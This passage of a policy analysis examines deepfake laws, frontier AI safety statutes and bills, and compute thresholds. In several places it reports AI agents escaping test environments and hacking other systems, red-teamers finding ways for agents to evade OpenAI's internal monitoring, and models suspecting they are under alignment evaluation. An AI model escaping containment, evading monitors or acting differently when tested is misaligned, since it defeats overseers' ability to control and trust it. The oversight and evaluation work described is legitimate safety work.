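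England and Wales have gone further than the United States in criminal law. Sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent has been an offence there since January 2024, even if the image only appears to show them. For the basic offence, prosecutors must prove that the defendant shared the image intentionally, without the person's consent and without reasonably believing that the person consented. They do not have to prove any intention to cause distress.

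In February 2026, soon after the Grok scandal, it also became an offence to intentionally create such an image of an adult, or ask someone else to create one, without the adult's consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. A man who makes a fake nude of his colleague and keeps it on his phone commits an offence in London but not under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Police will rarely learn of an image that nobody has shared, so the new offence will probably catch people mainly when officers search their devices for another reason. It does establish that making the image is itself wrong, and a victim who finds one can report it. The British government also announced that month that it would require platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours or face fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

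A 2025 Danish government proposal would use copyright law to give everyone a right over realistic digital imitations of their face, body and voice, lasting until 50 years after death. People could demand removal and claim compensation without showing that the imitation was sexual or had harmed them. Parody and satire would be exempt. Like the NO FAKES Act, the proposal is broad and would leave platforms to make difficult judgements about context.

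| Law or bill | Is making the image enough? | Must someone prove intent to harm, or harm? | Does it cover non-sexual fakes? | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act offence (adult victim) | No | Yes | No | Up to 2 years in prison |
| DEFIANCE Act (not yet law) | Yes | No, but the defendant must know of, or recklessly ignore, the lack of consent | No | $150,000 or $250,000 in damages |
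| England and Wales: sharing | No | Not for the basic offence | No | Up to 6 months, or 2 years if done to cause distress or for sexual gratification |
| England and Wales: creating or requesting | Yes | No | No | Up to 6 months |
| Danish proposal (2025) | No | No | Yes | Removal and compensation |

The British offences depend mainly on consent, while the American one also depends on harm and public concern. Those extra elements make prosecution harder, but they help the Act survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

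### Why election deepfake laws failed in court

California passed two laws on election deepfakes in 2024. AB 2655 required large platforms, in the months around an election, to block certain deceptive fakes of candidates and election officials, label others, and act on a valid report within 72 hours. AB 2839 applied to people who distributed such material and let anyone who received it sue.

A federal judge, John Mendez, ruled against both laws in August 2025. He found that the platform law conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that generally prevents states from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not have this problem because it is a federal law, and Congress, unlike a state, can create exceptions to Section 230.

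The law on distributors failed for a different reason. Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, had published a parody advertisement in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her own candidacy. Because the law singled out speech by its content, it had to pass "strict scrutiny", the most demanding constitutional test, which requires a law to serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. Mendez accepted that protecting elections was important, but in an earlier order, from October 2024, he had called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel". It covered material that was likely to damage a candidate's reputation or prospects, whether or not it did. It allowed parody only with a label in letters as large as the largest on the screen, and on Kohls's video that label would have filled the whole picture.

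Hawaii's law had similar faults. It criminalized recklessly distributing deceptive AI-made media during an election year if the media risked harming a candidate's reputation or changing how people voted, unless it carried a disclaimer. The satirical website The Babylon Bee challenged the law, and a federal judge struck it down in January 2026. Risk of harm is a very low threshold in politics, where most campaigning is meant to damage an opponent's prospects. This standard also forces satirists to guess in advance how a prosecutor will assess a joke.

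The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that speech does not lose its protection just because it is false, so lawmakers who want to restrict it usually have to identify a further harm, such as fraud or defamation. Laws against sexual deepfakes meet that requirement more easily than laws against political ones, because sexual deepfakes injure a particular person and contribute little to public debate. The supreme courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota have upheld laws against publishing real intimate images without consent, largely to protect privacy. That reasoning does not automatically extend to deepfakes, which reveal no true private information, but a judge could reach the same result by treating the fake as an attack on the victim's dignity and reputation.

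A narrower election law could probably survive a court challenge. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states may ban messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A state could therefore make it a crime to knowingly use a fake voice or image to mislead people about when, where or how to vote. Prosecutors would have to prove both knowledge and intent, so the law would not cover parody, which is not meant to mislead voters.

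In January 2024, a political consultant, Steve Kramer, arranged for thousands of New Hampshire voters to receive a call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone networks, fined him $6 million under existing rules against disguising the origin of a call, rather than under a deepfake law. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him in 2025 of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Even a law that survives a constitutional challenge may therefore fail to produce a conviction.

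The narrow version would also miss the fakes that worry campaigns most. A fake recording of a candidate insulting veterans, for example, contains no lie about voting procedures. The candidate could sue for defamation, but would have to prove that the publisher knew the recording was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, and a court would almost certainly rule after the election. Until then, the main remedy is for the candidate and the press to expose the fake quickly. Labels and watermarks might help, although people who set out to deceive will avoid using them.

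### How much can this level do?

Rules on sexual deepfakes have unusually broad support. The House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act by 409 votes to 2, and the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act without objection. Part of the reason is that a law against publishing intimate forgeries doesn't restrict other uses of AI.

Civil liberties groups disagree with legislators mainly about removal. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington digital-rights group, has endorsed the DEFIANCE Act, but its Becca Branum told CyberScoop that the size of the fines gives platforms a strong incentive to remove anything users report. A simple calculation supports her. If a moderator thinks a report has only a 1% chance of being valid, leaving the image up carries an expected penalty of as much as $531, while removing it costs perhaps a few cents in lost advertising. The Act also protects platforms from liability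 for good-faith removals where the facts make unlawful publication apparent, even if the image later proves lawful.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives little protection to people whose posts are removed. Unlike copyright law, it neither provides for a counter-notice nor allows lawsuits over knowingly false reports, so someone could use it to suppress lawful pornography, a news photograph or a rival's artwork. Congress could fix much of the problem by letting posters appeal. This would do little harm to victims, because platforms would still remove the image just as quickly and keep it down while they considered the appeal.

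Removal also comes late, because the 48 hours begin only when the victim has found the image and sent a valid request. The Act requires reasonable efforts only against known identical copies, so if a user crops the image, the victim may have to find the new version and send another request. Platforms can find copies by "hashing", which converts a file into a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. An ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel changes. "Perceptual" hashes can still match an image after cropping or recompression, but they also produce more false matches. The FTC has advised businesses to use hashing to stop removed images from reappearing, the *National Law Review* notes, but this advice is not binding.

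Foreign makers of deepfakes are easier to reach than critics of these laws often suggest. In June 2026 American authorities seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, two domains used to publish hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of famous women. In *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey describes this as the first domain seizure under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Italian police had reported the site to the Americans, who gathered evidence and shared it with France. French police then arrested a suspect in Nice and seized cryptocurrency. The countries worked through the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty. Its procedures for preserving and handing over digital evidence made the operation possible, according to the Council of Europe's *Domain names publishing nude digital forgeries of famous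 women seized* (2026).

The American authorities needed only to show a judge probable cause that a crime was taking place to seize the domains, a much lower standard than a conviction requires. The site was also an attractive target because it was large and public, and its victims included heads of state and first ladies. A woman whose former boyfriend posts one picture from an anonymous account abroad is unlikely to get the attention of police in three countries. The 48-hour removal duty is worth more to her because it works even if nobody knows who he is. But the Act exempts email, so the duty does not help if he emails the picture to her family, and a removal request will not delete the model on his computer.

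## What should the law require of companies that develop foundation models?

Laws on deepfakes mostly apply after someone has misused a model. The model's developer can act earlier, by testing it, adding safeguards or deciding not to release it. Governments have tried or proposed eight ways to influence those decisions. From lightest to heaviest, they can require a developer to publish its safety plans, report incidents, protect whistleblowers, allow outside audits, accept liability for harm, test models before release or obtain a licence, or they can order it to stop. California, New York and Illinois have chosen the lighter options. The EU can also restrict or withdraw a model, and a bill in Congress would let the US government suspend one.

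### Publication, incident reports and whistleblowers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. A large developer must write and publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it tests its models for catastrophic risks, which results it would consider dangerous and how it would respond. A risk is catastrophic, roughly, if a single incident involving a model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. New York's RAISE Act imposes the same duty. Its text, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, requires a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so a company that ignores its own plan breaks the law.

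Publishing a framework lets customers, investors and journalists compare companies, and gives the state a promise to enforce. But because the company writes the promise itself, the law rewards vague frameworks. "We will not release a model that scores above 60% on this test" could one day cost the company a fine, whereas "we will consider appropriate safeguards" probably couldn't. An early dispute over SB 53 involved ambiguous wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required, *Fortune* reported. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that this model did not need those safeguards.

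Incident reports deal with failures that developers' plans did not cover. A regulator that hears about one company's accident can warn the others, and a company that must report its accidents has more reason to prevent them. But it also has more reason not to look for them, because the reporting deadline usually starts when a company learns of an incident. A developer with poor monitoring will therefore have less to report than a careful one.

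The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models escaped into Hugging Face's systems in July, so California could have demanded a report only under a separate clause. That clause covers models that deceive their developers in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Yet a harmless escape is the kind of event a regulator would most like to hear about, because it gives a warning before anyone is hurt.

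Whistleblowers matter because a company may notice an incident and not report it. California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 forbid retaliation against employees who report dangers. They also require developers to tell covered employees their rights and give them an anonymous internal channel, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Managers have less to gain from hiding a bad result if they know a colleague can safely call the attorney general. California mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, so an engineer on another team who finds the same problem may have to rely on general employment law.

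### Outside audit

SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, made Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

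Audits change conduct partly because staff who expect an outsider to request the results of a safety test are more likely to run the test on time and record what happened. The Illinois auditor, however, checks only whether a company has kept its promises, and will have nothing to report if the company promises very little and does it. Judging whether the promises are good enough is a separate and much harder job.

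The developer also hires the auditor, who may be lenient in order to be hired again. The best evidence on this problem comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants then polluted less. A model's safety is far harder to measure than smoke, so an AI auditor has more room to be lenient. No American state assigns auditors to AI developers in this way.

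### How the laws in force compare

The EU's rules have two tiers. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

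The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that turns these broad duties into specific steps. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Companies that follow the code can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, while others must show compliance another way. The EU column below covers models with systemic risk, and its details come largely from the code.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
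|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit a year later | 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Published | Published | Published | Sent to the EU's AI Office; summary published where needed |
| Report on a new model | Published by the time of release | Published by the time of release | Published by the time of release | Sent to the AI Office by the time of release |
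| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Protection and an anonymous channel | No equivalent in the Act | Protection and an anonymous channel | EU whistleblower law covers breaches of the Act |
| Outside review | No duty to have one | No duty to have one | Yearly compliance audit | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
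| Registration | No | Yes | Yes | Developer must notify the Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American laws resemble each other because New York and Illinois copied California. New York's first version was tougher, allowing penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but amendments signed in March 2026 cut these to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The amendments kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) contrasts with California's 15 days. New York also gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules (Davis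 Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)), so the state can tighten the details without another vote in the legislature.

In Illinois, developers send incident reports to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. They must also send the agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). These summaries are important because a company may use its most capable model internally for months before the public hears of it.

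SB 53 and the EU's rules differ mainly in the size of their fines. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue faces at most $1 million for a violation of SB 53, or 0.01% of its revenue. The EU could fine the same company up to $300 million. A $1 million penalty might still embarrass a developer or worry its investors, but it is too small to make a company delay a product that earns that much in an hour.

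### Liability and a duty of care

Publication and audit requirements hold a company to its own promises, while a duty of care holds it to an outside standard, usually the precautions a reasonable developer would take. A company cannot lower that standard by promising less, but it may not learn exactly what the duty requires until a court rules after an accident.

Several senators want a duty of this kind. Marsha Blackburn's bill would require developers to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users, according to the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. Victims of a biological attack would probably never have used the model, so the word "users" would exclude many of the people a frontier safety law should protect. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different bill that would require developers of the most advanced models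 to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The senators had not published the bill's text when Stan (2026) described the talks in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a February 2026 bill separate from SB 315, takes the opposite approach. It would protect developers from liability for "critical harms" if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Developers would gain predictability, but a company that was merely careless would owe its victims nothing, so it would lose the financial reason to be more careful than its protocol required.

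SB 315 creates no right for victims to sue, according to a summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft. Victims of AI accidents in the United States therefore depend mostly on ordinary negligence law. A company's published framework could help them in a negligence case, because a lawyer can show a jury what the company said it would do.

### Tests, licences and the power to stop a model

Testing before release can reveal a dangerous ability while the developer can still withhold the model. The federal government's current programme is voluntary. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a June 2026 executive order under which some developers may share models with the government before release for cybersecurity and national security checks. Companies have good reasons to take part, since government experts know classified facts about weapons that no private tester does. But a company can leave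 a voluntary programme, and it will be most tempted to do so when a rival is about to release something better and a test might cause delay.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants to make testing compulsory. Under a framework she released in October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would set safety standards, and government and private testers would examine models continuously (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). One of her committee's aides suggested that government specialists might test whether models help with nuclear or biological weapons, while private testers look for agents that deceive their operators or escape. The framework has no legislative text and leaves penalties to be decided later.

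A licence of the kind Microsoft proposed goes further, because the developer has to persuade an official before it can proceed. None of the laws in the table requires one. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) comes closest in form, since it bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But this is only registration, in which the state learns who the company is and who owns it but does not decide whether its model is safe.

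Licensing gives officials the most influence over a developer, and the most opportunity to make serious mistakes. Officials tend to refuse licenses too often, because the public will blame them for approving a model that causes a disaster, but hardly anyone will notice a useful model that arrived a year late. If the government instead has the power to stop a model, the developer may proceed unless the government finds a reason to intervene. The EU has had this power over general-purpose models since August 2026, and can order their withdrawal from the market. This approach burdens safe developers much less than licensing does, but works only if the government discovers the danger in time.

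### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill numbered H.R. 9925, contains nearly all these tools. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would displace state laws on the same subjects. It sets duties that increase across three tiers of developer, defined by training compute, revenue and spending on AI.

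The bill would first require large developers to publish a framework like California's and begin following it within a year of enactment. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set the framework's minimum contents, which should reduce developers' incentive to be vague. The framework would have to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally and whether to release it. An outside auditor would check compliance every year. The auditor could not have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee could not depend on the findings.

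Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, would also have to publish a transparency report by the time it released a new or substantially changed model. The report would give the model's intended uses, the restrictions on it, the results of any catastrophic risk assessments under the company's framework, and how much outsiders were involved. A developer that knowingly made a false statement would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, or up to $365 million for a false report left uncorrected for a year.

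Developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours to the police if somebody's life was in imminent danger. Unlike SB 53, the bill counts loss of control as an incident even if nobody is hurt. It doesn't define "loss of control", though the July escape from OpenAI's test environment would seem to qualify. The report must give only the date, the reason the event counts as an incident and whether it involved internal use, with further details left to regulation. The bill gives the Under Secretary no general power to subpoena documents or question witnesses about what went wrong.

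Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. This verifier would judge whether the company's precautions were adequate, which an Illinois auditor does not have to do. It would see unredacted records and have access to staff and systems. At least every six months it would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The company would have 14 days to say what it intended to fix, and the verifier seven more to say whether that was enough. The Under Secretary would receive this opinion within 30 days of the original report. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

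The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of the model. The table shows a possible timeline for an order if the developer took the full time allowed to request a hearing and the Secretary took the full time allowed to decide.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 10 | The developer applies for a hearing, on the last day it can |
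| 40 | The Secretary rules against the developer and issues a final order |
| 45 | The provisional order would have lapsed by now without a final one |
| 130 | The final order lapses, unless the Secretary makes a new finding and renews it |

The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, but could skip both in an emergency. The government would have to justify the order at the hearing, but courts could hear only constitutional challenges until there was a final order. A developer might lose 45 days of business to a mistaken order before any judge considered the facts. That loss is reasonable if the system is helping someone build a weapon, but a false alarm would be very expensive for the developer and give rivals time to gain ground. Violating an order would carry penalties of up to $10 million per day, and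 wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill provides little between the verifier's advice and a suspension. It punishes a company that shuts its verifier out or fails to reply, but does not list rejecting the advice as a violation. The Under Secretary's regulations might close that gap, since they must cover when corrective action becomes mandatory. Otherwise a company could reject its verifier's advice every six months, and the Secretary could intervene only after finding an imminent catastrophe. A power to order specific corrections would be more useful than either advice or suspension. Trahan released a summary of an updated bill on 19 November, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service).

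The July bill also relies on an office that it barely sets up. It creates the Under Secretary's office in a single line of its definitions, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out, yet gives that office 180 days to write three sets of rules. It also omits the $100 million a year and the special pay for technical experts that an earlier draft had authorised. The duty to hire a verifier begins only a year after the office first licenses one with spare capacity. If the office takes its full 180 days to write the rules, that duty will not begin until about a year and a half after enactment, and it will never begin if the office licenses no such verifier.

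Advocacy groups have mostly welcomed the bill with reservations. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers have no way to report violations. Members of the public, including employees, could confidentially report incidents to the Under Secretary, but the bill would not stop an employer from firing them for it. The sponsors' earlier draft prohibited retaliation, so restoring the protection should be easy.

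### What outside reviewers have found

Some developers already let outsiders examine their safety claims, and the results are the best available evidence of what independent verification could achieve. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (pursuing goals their developer did not intend). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* gives METR's best guess that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

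METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who relied on publication alone would have formed too favourable a view, which is a strong argument for requiring outside access. An auditor who only checked compliance might have missed the problem too, since a company can follow its procedures and still reach a conclusion that its evidence doesn't support. And if risk is low only because the model's capability is limited, that conclusion will no longer hold once the company trains a better model, so a yearly audit could be out of date within months.

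In a second review, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. It also reports that when the work began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors every such run for its most capable models. The review may not have caused that change, but a few weeks of deep access uncovered weaknesses that no reader of a published framework could have found.

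Both reviews depended on the companies' consent, and a company with more to hide could decline. That is the main reason the law should require outside review. A legal requirement would also give reviewers recourse if a company disliked their conclusions and refused to invite them again.

Models may also suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that suspects a test can still behave as it would elsewhere, but the test result alone won't show whether it did. This matters most for laws that would make release depend on passing. Those laws should also require evidence that is harder for a model to game, such as records of what it did during months of ordinary internal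 use, and should give outside reviewers access to those records.

Enforcement has hardly begun. California appears to have issued no public fines under SB 53 as of early December 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reports that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, after AI agents from both companies escaped test environments and hacked other systems. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, 2026) notes that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the EU's strongest powers over developers do not apply to some of the most serious incidents so far.

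### Can developers keep their trade secrets?

Developers object that outside review exposes trade secrets. They have a point about publication, because a detailed account of a training method helps competitors and a detailed account of a safeguard helps people trying to break it. In November, METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers.

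METR read the evidence before Anthropic removed it from the public version. The FRONTIER Act would work similarly. A developer could redact its published reports but would have to explain the redactions. It could also make auditors read documents on its premises without taking notes. The Attorney General could challenge a redaction in a verifier's report, and the Under Secretary would then review it. The need for secrecy is a good reason to choose reviewers carefully and punish leaks, but not to do without them.

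A verifier's independence is harder to protect than a company's secrets. Under the bill, the developer would choose and pay its verifier, as factories in Gujarat did. Fathom, a group that supports the bill, hopes for a competitive market of verifiers. Competition would lower prices and might improve methods, but verifiers could also compete by being lenient. The bill would let the Under Secretary revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough. It would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, which might persuade cautious firms to enter the market but would remove one reason to be thorough. Assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a central fund would protect their independence better. The fees that the bill already includes for large developers could finance the fund.

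### Who decides what is safe enough?

Verification, licensing and suspension require someone to define "safe enough", whereas publication, incident reports and whistleblower protection don't. Under the FRONTIER Act's standard for verifiers, precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, taking into account how likely and how large each is.

Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $200 billion and has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes a cost-benefit review. If the chance is 3%, the expected loss is $300 billion and the model fails. No existing test can reliably distinguish 1% from 3%, so the result would depend largely on who made the estimate.

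The standard has another fault that better estimates wouldn't fix. Suppose a $1 million safeguard would cut the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, reducing the expected loss by $50 billion. The model would pass without the safeguard because the model's total benefits already exceed its total risks. The more useful a model is, the more avoidable risk the standard would allow. In Shavell's model of accidents, a company should keep adding precautions as long as each one prevents more harm than it costs. Congress could write that rule into the bill and keep the comparison of total benefits and risks as a further condition for release.

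The law can enforce a safety requirement without defining safety precisely, although critics of licensing disagree. Courts have applied equally imprecise standards, such as reasonable care, for well over a century, and have made them clearer case by case. But unlike a court, which usually has an accident to examine, a verifier has to judge a catastrophe that hasn't happened, with few precedents, so its early decisions will involve a lot of guesswork. A finding that a company's precautions are inadequate should therefore lead first to specific corrections, with suspension reserved for clear and urgent danger.

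### Misuse and the burden on smaller firms

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about phishing is also an objection to punishing developers for what other people do with their models. The FRONTIER Act meets part of this objection because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information publicly available elsewhere and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Most of the duties it imposes also concern things developers control, such as testing their models, securing the weights and reporting what goes wrong.

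The reply fails once a model's weights are public. An emergency order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted together with them, but an unconnected person who had already downloaded the model would be free to keep running it. Under the bill, publishing an existing model's weights may count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new transparency report. However, the company could publish the report and the weights on the same day. A waiting period between the two would give reviewers time to object.

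The remaining objection is that heavy rules help the companies that can afford them. A compliance programme costing $5 million a year would take 1% of revenue from a developer with $500 million, but only 0.05% from one with $10 billion. California and New York limit the main duties to developers with revenue above $500 million, and the FRONTIER Act requires verifiers only for the very largest, so start-ups are mostly exempt. The objection is stronger for a company just above one of these thresholds, which has the same duties as a rival twenty times its size.

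A shortage of verifiers could also favour the largest companies, which could outbid smaller rivals for verifiers' time. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of verifiers and whether they can meet demand. But the bill does not cap verifiers' fees or reserve any of their time for the smaller companies in the top tier.

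## Is training compute a good test of who should be regulated?

A law on frontier developers has to define them, preferably in a way that lets a company tell whether it is covered before it trains anything. Most such laws set a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers use compute as a proxy for risk because they expect dangerous abilities to appear first in the models trained with the most compute.

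### Why lawmakers chose compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of using training compute to decide who should be regulated. Before training begins, a developer knows roughly how much compute a model will need, because reserving tens of thousands of GPUs requires planning how long to run them. The law can therefore require a company to protect a model's weights starting on the first day of training, before there is anything to test.

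Outsiders can also check a developer's training compute, since a cloud company can estimate it without seeing the customer's code or data. In practice, regulators still rely largely on what developers tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing rules include no independent technical way to verify reported compute or detect undisclosed training runs. When a developer owns its data centre, there is also no cloud provider to check its figure.

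The other advantage of a compute threshold is that it spares small developers without their having to ask for an exemption, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a training run at about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26. They assume a low rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, and leave out salaries and experiments.

The defence of training compute as a test is limited. More compute usually lowers a model's "loss", a measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss usually brings greater capability, and greater capability usually brings greater risk, but none of these links is perfect and the errors accumulate. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between the two would be only about 0.5 (0.8^3).

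Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should trigger scrutiny but generally should not decide which safeguards a developer must adopt. Compute is a crude measure, so it can justify light duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model, but more burdensome duties should depend on what the tests find. Similarly, under American environmental regulation, a high concentration of a contaminant leads to a fuller risk assessment rather than an immediate clean-up. Heim and Koessler allow some precautions from the start, such as securing the weights, if the developer can drop them once the model proves harmless. They also think most AI law should ignore compute. For example, a discriminatory hiring tool does the same damage to applicants regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

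The EU AI Act roughly follows this design. Crossing 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which a developer can try to rebut with evidence about its model. The same threshold also triggers a duty to reduce risks, which seems to go further than Heim and Koessler recommend. However, they argue that the code of practice can vary the required measures according to test results.

### Where the thresholds lie

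| Rule | Training compute | Status in December 2026 | Effect of crossing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, lower tier | 10^23 | In force | Suggests that a model is general-purpose |
| EU AI Act, upper tier | 10^25 | In force | Creates a presumption of systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force | Makes the model a frontier model |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Makes the model a frontier model |
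| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Pending in Congress | Makes the model a frontier model |
| 2023 US executive order | 10^26 | Revoked | Required reports to the government |
| 2023 US executive order, biological models | 10^23 | Revoked | Required reports to the government |

Meta's largest Llama 3 model, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the EU's upper threshold and below the American one. Heim and Koessler placed the most advanced models in 2024 between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so the EU's threshold covered existing models, while the American one would cover only the next generation.

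Both thresholds are now below the compute used to train leading models. The largest known training run listed by Epoch AI, a research institute, is for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, puts leading models at roughly 10^27. Relative to leading models, the American threshold of 10^26 is therefore about where the European one was two years ago.

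Sacks was attacking a draft federal bill, written by Anthropic, that would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. He said in October that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The trend in chip prices supports his prediction. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If rental prices followed, the $7 million run of 2024 would cost about $3 million today, which many start-ups can afford. A compute threshold that exempts small companies when a legislature sets it will gradually come to cover them.

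The revoked threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, was 10^23 FLOP, a thousand times lower than the general one. Specialised biological tools need about a hundred times less compute than general models, so a general threshold would miss nearly all of them. But at Heim and Koessler's prices, 10^23 FLOP cost only about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a separate threshold makes sense, because data quality matters more for these tools and researchers know less about how their abilities grow with compute. None of the current laws in the table has a separate threshold for biology.

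### How many models cross them?

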